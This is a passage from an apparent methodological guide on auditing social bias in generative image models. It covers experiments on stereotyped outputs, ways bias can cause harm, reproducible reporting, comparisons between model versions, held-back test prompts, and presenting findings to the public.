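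Twelve of the 20 profiles had photographs of real people and were identical in all three groups. The other eight were mixed in among them and had the same written qualifications in every group, but different pictures. The first group saw ordinary photographs, the second saw retouched versions of them, and the third saw generated faces. The table shows how the groups judged the twelve real candidates.

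| Pictures on the other eight profiles | Real candidates advanced to interview | Hireability, compared with first group (1–7 scale) | Trustworthiness, compared with first group (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | – | – |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | no difference | no difference |
| Generated faces | 72.5% | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Real candidates thus lost about one interview in 20 because of the pictures on other people's applications. This could happen without anyone in the experiment forming a new belief about a social group, and the candidates who lost interviews weren't in the generated pictures.

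The evidence for this effect is moderate. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 4% of the time for hireability and interviews, and less than 1% of the time for trustworthiness. The differences were no larger for later candidates, after participants had seen more of the generated faces, although a gradual effect would be hard to detect in such a short sequence.

A bigger limitation is that Alvero and colleagues picked the eight generated faces for their attractiveness. Earlier raters had given them an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. None of the 23 generators in the human ratings averaged more than 5.2, so the experiment doesn't show how typical output would affect people. Everyone in the third group also saw the same eight faces. As with an audit that uses only eight prompts, adding participants can't show whether another eight faces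 would have had the same effect.

The experiment also can't show that attractiveness was the cause. The generated faces looked more polished too, and their racial mix differed from that of the photographs. The retouching was much too slight to test the effect of attractiveness. Other raters had identified these eight faces as generated in 79% of their judgments, so participants may also have noticed that some pictures were fake and become suspicious of every candidate. But participants rated the candidates with generated faces as slightly more trustworthy, which counts against this explanation.

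### Which picture people choose

People who use an image generator often get several pictures and publish one. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied how the pictures offered affect which one people choose. They collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found that the generators amplified sex and racial stereotypes by offering more stereotyped pictures than non-stereotyped ones. They then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults.

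Participants were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped, and their existing biases also influenced the choice. When made aware of the stereotypes, participants could correct themselves if a stereotype seemed harmful, but they didn't choose fewer stereotypes that seemed harmless.

If four of the five storyboards for a floor cleaner show a woman mopping, a customer who picks one at random will choose a mopping woman 80% of the time. Customers will avoid those storyboards only if they notice the pattern and dislike it. Many won't, because a woman with a mop looks harmless and is what they expected. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports a user study in which people often considered stereotyped images closer to their expectations. A warning would therefore probably change customers' choices less than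 a more varied set of storyboards would.

These experiments are useful to an auditor because they connect the distribution of a model's outputs to which pictures people select. They don't show that the selected pictures harm anyone who sees them.

### When each user sees only a few outputs

A company might object that a customer who receives five storyboards can't learn anything from a pattern that takes 400 storyboards to detect. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this objection from three experiments with 1,881 Americans.

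Participants believed they were testing a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures of people for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse. The researchers had made the pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and controlled how many showed women. A comparison group saw only pictures of things like books and birds. Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when "men" and "brilliant" share a key. A higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

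| Pictures in the first experiment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 |
| All four show the stereotypical gender | 0.18 |
| Three of four show the stereotypical gender | 0.15 |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 |
| All four show the opposite gender | 0.10 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen the association. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was a rise of 0.16 standard deviations, so any effect of 48 fully stereotyped pictures was small. The pictures didn't change what participants openly said about gender and brilliance either. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already held the stereotype and that so few pictures couldn't add to it.

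Pictures that contradicted the stereotype weakened the association in the first experiment. In the second, people who saw these pictures scored lower than people who had seen no pictures, but not clearly lower than those who had seen only pictures of objects. In the third, there was no reduction. Averaged over the three experiments, the reduction compared with pictures of objects is about 0.04, which could easily be due to chance.

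Sim and colleagues describe Vlasceanu and Amodio's *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), in which people who saw stereotyped search results for occupations favored men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones. A difference between two such groups can arise because stereotyped pictures increase bias or because balanced ones reduce it, so an experiment needs a neutral group to separate the two explanations. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* that, before their own experiments, nobody had shown that interacting with generative AI raises stereotypical bias above its earlier level.

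Even a few outputs can have an effect, since eight faces were enough in the hiring experiment. But those faces were extreme, and participants judged other candidates within minutes of seeing them. The company's objection holds up reasonably well for the effect of a single session on beliefs about social groups.

The evidence that such patterns affect people is weaker for frequent users. A customer who requests five storyboards a week will see 260 in a year, and no experiment described here lasted a year. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often agreed more with the stereotype about brilliance, with a correlation of 0.19 in the second experiment. But as with the early television surveys, something other than use could explain the correlation. For example, men agreed with the stereotype more than women did, and if men also use image generators more, that alone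 could produce some of the correlation.

The objection also doesn't account for the possibility that people other than the requester will see the output, or that it could do harm without changing anyone's mind.

### Three routes from a pattern to a harm

If the concern is that *repeated exposure* will change users' own beliefs, the auditor first needs to know how many outputs individual users see. Company logs can show this, but a count of all outputs can't, because a million pictures might go to a million people or to a thousand. The auditor then needs an experiment that compares people who see a realistic number of outputs with the measured skew, people who see a balanced set, and people who see neutral material. A test some weeks later would show whether any change lasts. The experiment should measure the belief or decision the audit is about, since an effect on reaction times may not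 carry over to hiring.

Harm through *publication* can come from a single output if a million people see it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* notes that generated pictures can influence people who never use the system but come across its output, for instance on social media. The storyboards are a clear example, because a customer may turn one into a commercial. The auditor has to code what customers publish as well as what the model generates, because customers may reject the stereotyped storyboards or prefer them. The auditor also needs audience figures and evidence that the published material affects viewers. Research on television and advertising is more relevant here than to private use, because many viewers see the same material.

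The third route is *unequal treatment*, where some people get a worse result even if nobody's beliefs change. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Alvero and colleagues, language models made less favorable judgments about the employment and criminality of people who wrote in African American English. Screening job applicants with such a model would put those people at a disadvantage, whatever the employer believed.

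A skew in pictures can have a milder effect of this kind. Suppose 98% of the nurses in a model's pictures are women, and a female and a male nurse each want a picture of someone like themselves for a clinic's website. The woman will nearly always get one on the first attempt, while the man will need 50 attempts on average. But he can ask for a male nurse, so the disadvantage may amount to typing one more word. The auditor should check whether that request works and whether the pictures are as good as the woman's.

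This is the only one of the three routes where an audit alone can supply most of the evidence. The auditor sends matched requests that differ only in the group concerned, and codes an outcome that the people affected care about, such as a refusal, a worse answer or the number of attempts. If the harm comes from a decision, the auditor also has to show that somebody uses the output to make that decision. The housework gap in the storyboards isn't obviously unequal treatment, because every customer who makes the same request faces the same skew. It would be unequal treatment if customers who asked for a man cleaning got refusals or poorer storyboards.

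The table gives examples of wording for the invented audit.

| Route | Claim that the codes can't support | What the auditor can write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | "The storyboards make customers more sexist." | "The share of women doing housework is twice the share of men. We did not test whether seeing this changes customers' beliefs." |
| Publication | "The model is filling television with housewives." | "Customers choose from a set in which women do housework more often than men. We do not know which storyboards become commercials or who sees them." |
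| Unequal treatment | "The model serves customers who want to show men cleaning less well." | "We did not compare requests for a man cleaning with requests for a woman cleaning." |

Auditors can help readers judge whether a pattern matters by naming the closest evidence and saying how it differs from the case at hand. This is more informative than the common statement that a pattern "may reinforce stereotypes", which is hard to fault but applies to almost any skew. For the storyboards, the auditor could write that television viewing has a correlation of about 0.10 with gender-role attitudes, that researchers disagree about how much of that correlation is due to television's influence, and that nobody has tested the effect of storyboards.

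Missing evidence doesn't justify calling a pattern harmless either. The experiments by Sim and colleagues make a large effect from one session unlikely, but they don't show what happens over a year of use or when an advertisement reaches millions of people.

A company can reasonably act before anyone has settled whether a measured pattern matters to people. If adding one sentence to the model's instructions would divide housework more evenly among the characters in storyboards without making the storyboards worse, even weak evidence of harm is enough reason to add it. If the change would cause refusals or add false information to material people rely on for facts, the company should ask for stronger evidence first.

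## Reporting the audit and repeating it when the model changes

If the company in the invented storyboard example adds a sentence to the model's instructions asking it to divide housework more evenly, somebody has to repeat the audit to find out whether the change works. They may be doing so a year later, with none of the original coders, so they need a written record of how the first audit was done.

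### What another team needs

The entries in the middle column are invented.

| What to publish | Storyboard example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All 80 requests word for word, and the rule for drawing them from the 6,000 on file | A new team writes its own prompts and gets different results for that reason |
| Access point | Developer interface, through the company's own code | The new team tests a different product |
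| Dates and version | 3–7 March, with the model's version number | Nobody knows which model the figures describe |
| Settings | Every value, including defaults | A changed default looks like a changed model |
| Exclusions | 12 refusals by product type, each with its replacement | Readers can't tell what the model declined to write |
| Codebook | The final text, with all borderline cases | New coders apply other rules |
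| Agreement | Alpha and the underlying counts for each variable | One weak variable hides behind the others |
| Dropped variables | "Ironic tone", alpha 0.41 | The next team repeats the failure |
| Raw codes | One row per person, with the prompt number and each coder's code | Nobody can recalculate the margins or apply other weights |
| Outputs | All 400 storyboards | New coders have nothing old to recode |

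For a consumer app, the settings include the state of the account. A report should record whether the account was new and whether memory and personalization were on. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, for example, tested ChatGPT's pictures on a fresh account opened with a new email address.

Including the outputs in the report matters because the product that generated them may disappear, even if it seems that anyone could generate more. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Flathers and colleagues had collected their videos about depression from the app five months earlier. Nobody can now collect another 50, so any later check has to use the videos they saved.

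### What authors leave out

Media researchers have known for decades what they should report, but many have not reported it. *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) examined 581 content analyses from three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010. Of these, 140 (24%) reported no reliability check. The table covers the other 441.

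| What the article reported | Share of the 441 |
|---|---|
| Number of units in the reliability sample | 64% |
| A coefficient that corrects for chance | 49% |
| A random reliability sample, or a check on all units | 37% |
| How the authors drew that sample, in enough detail to repeat it | 34% |
| A chance-corrected coefficient for every variable | 27% |

Only one in five of all 581 articles therefore met the last standard. Lovejoy and colleagues point out that variables that need no judgment, such as the newspaper's name or the date, raise the average reliability across all variables. In the storyboards, coders copy the product type from the prompt and would agree on it perfectly. If two such variables have an alpha of 1.00 and a third variable has an alpha of 0.40, the average is 0.80, which looks respectable.

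Over the 26 years, authors became better at reporting coefficients but not at reporting how they chose the reliability sample. Lovejoy and colleagues suggest this is because textbooks give less guidance on sampling than on coefficients, though their data can't show whether that is the reason.

The review measures what authors reported, and some may have done more than they reported. If an article didn't say that its reliability sample was random, the coders recorded it as not random. For a reader who wants to repeat the study, it hardly matters whether the sample wasn't random or the article just didn't say. The review also stops in 2010, so it doesn't show how well auditors of generative models do. Lovejoy and colleagues offered their own coding protocol only on request, the same arrangement that left Dauria without McArthur and Resko's codebook.

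### Separating a new model from new coders

Suppose the company switches to a new model after a year, and a new team sends it the same 80 prompts and applies the same codebook. The old coders found 80% of the women and 40% of the men doing housework. The new coders find 65% and 35%. Housework seems to have become rarer for both groups, especially for women.

Before accepting this result, the new team should code some of the old storyboards. In the invented table, the new team is stricter than the old one about what counts as housework.

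| | Old model, old coders | Old model, new coders | New model, new coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women doing housework | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Men doing housework | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points | 30 points |

The first and second columns differ only in who coded the storyboards, and the second and third differ only in which model generated them. With the same coders, the new model gives women slightly less housework and men slightly more, whereas in the raw comparison both did less.

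The gap shrinks by 10 points either way, but only because the new coders are equally strict with both groups. If they had found 70% of the women and 40% of the men in the old storyboards, the old gap would already have been 30 points, and the entire improvement would have come from the change of coders. The recoded sample therefore has to be random and large enough for each group, and the report should give its margin of error along with the others.

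Ideally, the new coders receive old and new storyboards shuffled together, without knowing which are which, because a coder who knows that the company has tried to fix the housework gap may see men cleaning where the storyboards don't clearly show it.

The same check works for automated coders. If the team replaces the language model that did the coding, the replacement should recode old outputs too. People still have to code a validation sample from the new outputs, because software and human raters can disagree about the direction of a trend, as they did across successive versions of Midjourney.

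Repeating the audit with the same prompts shows whether the model changed. If customers have started asking for other things, the auditor can find out what they now receive by drawing a second sample from current requests and reporting it separately. If new outputs need a new category, the auditor should put it in a new variable so that the old entries stay comparable.

A comparison between versions can also mislead when the sample is small. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested two new image models, compares them with their predecessor on a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures. For extremism, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture fell from 2.56% to zero. These percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the whole fall would be one picture.

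The card includes a suitable test, McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes. It checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. None of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant on this test. The test needs one yes-or-no result per prompt, so the storyboard auditor, who has five outputs per prompt, should instead compare the two versions' averages for each prompt.

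How often to repeat an audit depends on how often the model changes, and models change often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists four image models with dates from 20 November 2025 to 6 October 2026, the latest being Nano Banana 2.1. Its newest card for a model that makes video, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dates from 5 November. OpenAI published cards for two generations of its image model less than five months apart. An audit that takes a year will usually describe a model that people have stopped using, so it makes sense to keep a short version ready to repeat, with the main variables and the same prompts.

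### Keeping some prompts back

Publishing the prompts lets others repeat the audit, but it also lets a developer improve the result on those 80 requests alone. This can happen unintentionally if the prompts end up in training data, or if an engineer tests each change against the published set because it is convenient.

An auditor can draw 160 requests at random, publish 80 of them, also chosen at random, and keep the other 80 secret. Because the split is random, the two halves should give similar results apart from sampling error. Suppose that after an update, the housework gap falls from 40 to 5 points on the published prompts but only from 40 to 35 on the secret ones. The developer has then fixed little beyond the published prompts. If both halves improve by about the same amount, it doesn't matter much whether anyone tuned the model on the published half.

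Outsiders can't check prompts that the auditor keeps secret. The auditor can, however, publish the rule for drawing them and a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute later to confirm that the file hasn't changed. Sending a prompt through a developer's interface also gives the developer a copy, so the auditor should publish some of the secret prompts after each round and replace them with new ones from the same source.

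### Rechecking the rest after a fix

When the company tests its new instruction, it should alternate between running the model with and without the instruction in the same week. A comparison with last year's storyboards would mix the effect of the instruction with the effects of everything else that has changed since.

The coders should then apply the whole codebook, not just the entry on housework. The model might now show men cleaning but make them comically bad at it. It might also fail to show a grandmother doing the washing when a customer asks for one, or refuse more requests. The auditor should decide beforehand how much worse the model may become in each of these respects.

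OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how one measure can get worse while the headline measures improve. It compares the image generator OpenAI released in March 2025 with the older DALL·E 3, on prompts such as "a doctor" that don't specify gender or race. The table gives the results for pictures that show a single person.

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
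| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

White people's share fell and variety rose, but East Asian people became rarer, with their share in pictures of groups falling from 13% to 4%. An auditor who checked only the share of white people, or only overall variety, would have missed this. The change came with a new model rather than a single fix, but a fix can have the same effect.

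OpenAI also checked for the opposite error, adding variety where the prompt rules it out, which had embarrassed Google a year earlier. It used prompts whose wording or historical subject determines who should appear, such as "the founding fathers", and measured how often the pictures matched. The score rose from 92% to 97%, so the added variety had not made these pictures less accurate. Any audit of a fix for representational bias should include such prompts.

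The figures for "more than one gender in 20 tries" can easily make a model's output seem more varied than it is. A set of 19 women and one man counts as varied, and the result depends heavily on the number of tries. A model that draws a woman 98% of the time will produce at least one man in 20 pictures for about a third of such prompts, and in 100 pictures for 87% of them. Coding errors also inflate the figures. If every picture for a prompt showed the same gender and the automated coder mislabeled 3% of them, the prompt would still count as varied 46% of the time. The addendum's section on bias gives no error rates for the coder.

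OpenAI also reports entropy, on a scale from 0 for a single gender to 1 for an even split. The new model scored 0.27 for images of one person, but a set that is 79% male has an entropy of 0.74 when all its images are pooled. The reported score is apparently an average over prompts. If so, most of the variation in gender comes from the model drawing men for some prompts and women for others, and someone who repeats a prompt will usually get the same gender.

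### What developers publish

The 2025 addendum gives more information about distributions than the cards that followed it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports how many pictures from adversarial prompts broke the rules and how many of those the filters caught. In standard mode, 3,085 of 3,112 attempts (99.1%) ended safely. OpenAI's September card for version 2.5 likewise divides results into safe, blocked and unsafe. Neither card gives the share of any group among the people depicted, so a model that drew every nurse as a woman could have received the same scores.

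Cards for video are no better in this respect. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how well the filters block unsafe videos and let harmless ones through. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (May 2025 version) does mention a distribution, acknowledging that Veo 3 appears to favor lighter skin tones when the prompt doesn't specify race, and that certain words lead it to show certain groups for no good reason. But it gives no numbers, so nobody can use it to judge whether a later version improved.

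Developers may measure more than they publish. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* states that specialized teams independent of the developers evaluated the model for representation. But the cards don't show whether OpenAI's current image model draws more East Asian people than its 2025 model did, so a buyer who wants to know would have to commission an audit.

### Why companies don't use the research measures

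Academic researchers have published many tools for measuring representational harms in language models. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people who measure such harms as part of their jobs, half of them at large technology companies. Eleven doubted that the public tools measure what they are supposed to, for instance because of mislabeled data or conflicting definitions of harm. Eleven also found the tools too general for their products; a dataset of generic sentences, for example, is of little use for measuring harms in a customer service chat.

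Six of the practitioners interviewed were uneasy about public test sets because a model might have trained on them. Some used a suitable public set only as inspiration for a private one, which is a way of holding prompts back. The interviews show that practitioners worry about models training on test sets, but not how often this distorts results.

Other obstacles had less to do with the quality of the tools. Three participants mentioned licensing and security, and two had no time to look for tools. Two saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds. Some reported that colleagues thought measuring wasn't worthwhile because a well-trained model was so unlikely to demean anyone outright. These colleagues overlooked absence and confinement, which can occur without any demeaning output.

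The study had only twelve participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and confidentiality agreements kept others from taking part, so it can't show how common each complaint is in the industry. But the complaints suggest what would make an audit report useful to a company. A codebook and a rule for drawing prompts are easier to adapt than a finished test set, because the company can apply them to its own requests. Reporting coder agreement for each variable addresses some of the doubts about accuracy.

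Four participants also wanted specific assurances about quality and thought software testing methods might provide them better. A set-level audit can give a pass or fail result if the company requires, for example, the whole confidence interval for the housework gap to lie below 10 points. If the company compared only the estimate with the limit, a version with a gap close to 10 points could pass one week and fail the next by chance.

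### Showing the findings to the public

Most people will never read a table of alphas. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) instead blends a model's pictures for each prompt into one portrait. Its software generates many pictures of, say, "a doctor", discards those with turned or tilted faces, lines up the eyes, and takes the median color value at each point across the remaining pictures. The paper applies this method to 40 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL.

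Ding and colleagues tested the portraits on 291 Americans. One group saw the portraits and another saw a conventional table of the same model's results. Both groups noticed the skews in gender and skin tone, and their trust in AI outputs fell by similar amounts. People spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table. Ding and colleagues conclude that the portraits communicate bias as effectively in less time. This is reasonable, but the test doesn't prove that the two formats are equally effective, and participants may have reported biases they already expected.

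A blended portrait also hides how much the underlying pictures vary, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures show light-skinned people and 40 show dark-skinned people. The median falls among the lighter 60, so the portrait will look light-skinned, much as it would if 98 of the pictures showed light-skinned people. Software classified six of the 40 blended portraits as women, but this doesn't mean 15% of the underlying pictures showed women. A reader who sees only the portraits could easily think the model never draws a female judge.

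Blending also removes settings and actions, so it could not show who cleans in the storyboards. Ding and colleagues also warn that portraits circulating without an explanation could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose, and a blended face captioned "a felon" clearly could do so.

The auditor could instead print 20 randomly chosen storyboards beside two counts: 240 of 300 women do housework, and 200 of 500 men do. The auditor should state the unit being counted, since readers of Taka and colleagues' chart confused a share of appearances with a share of the cast. The random choice matters because a company will reasonably suspect an auditor who picks the 20 most embarrassing examples.
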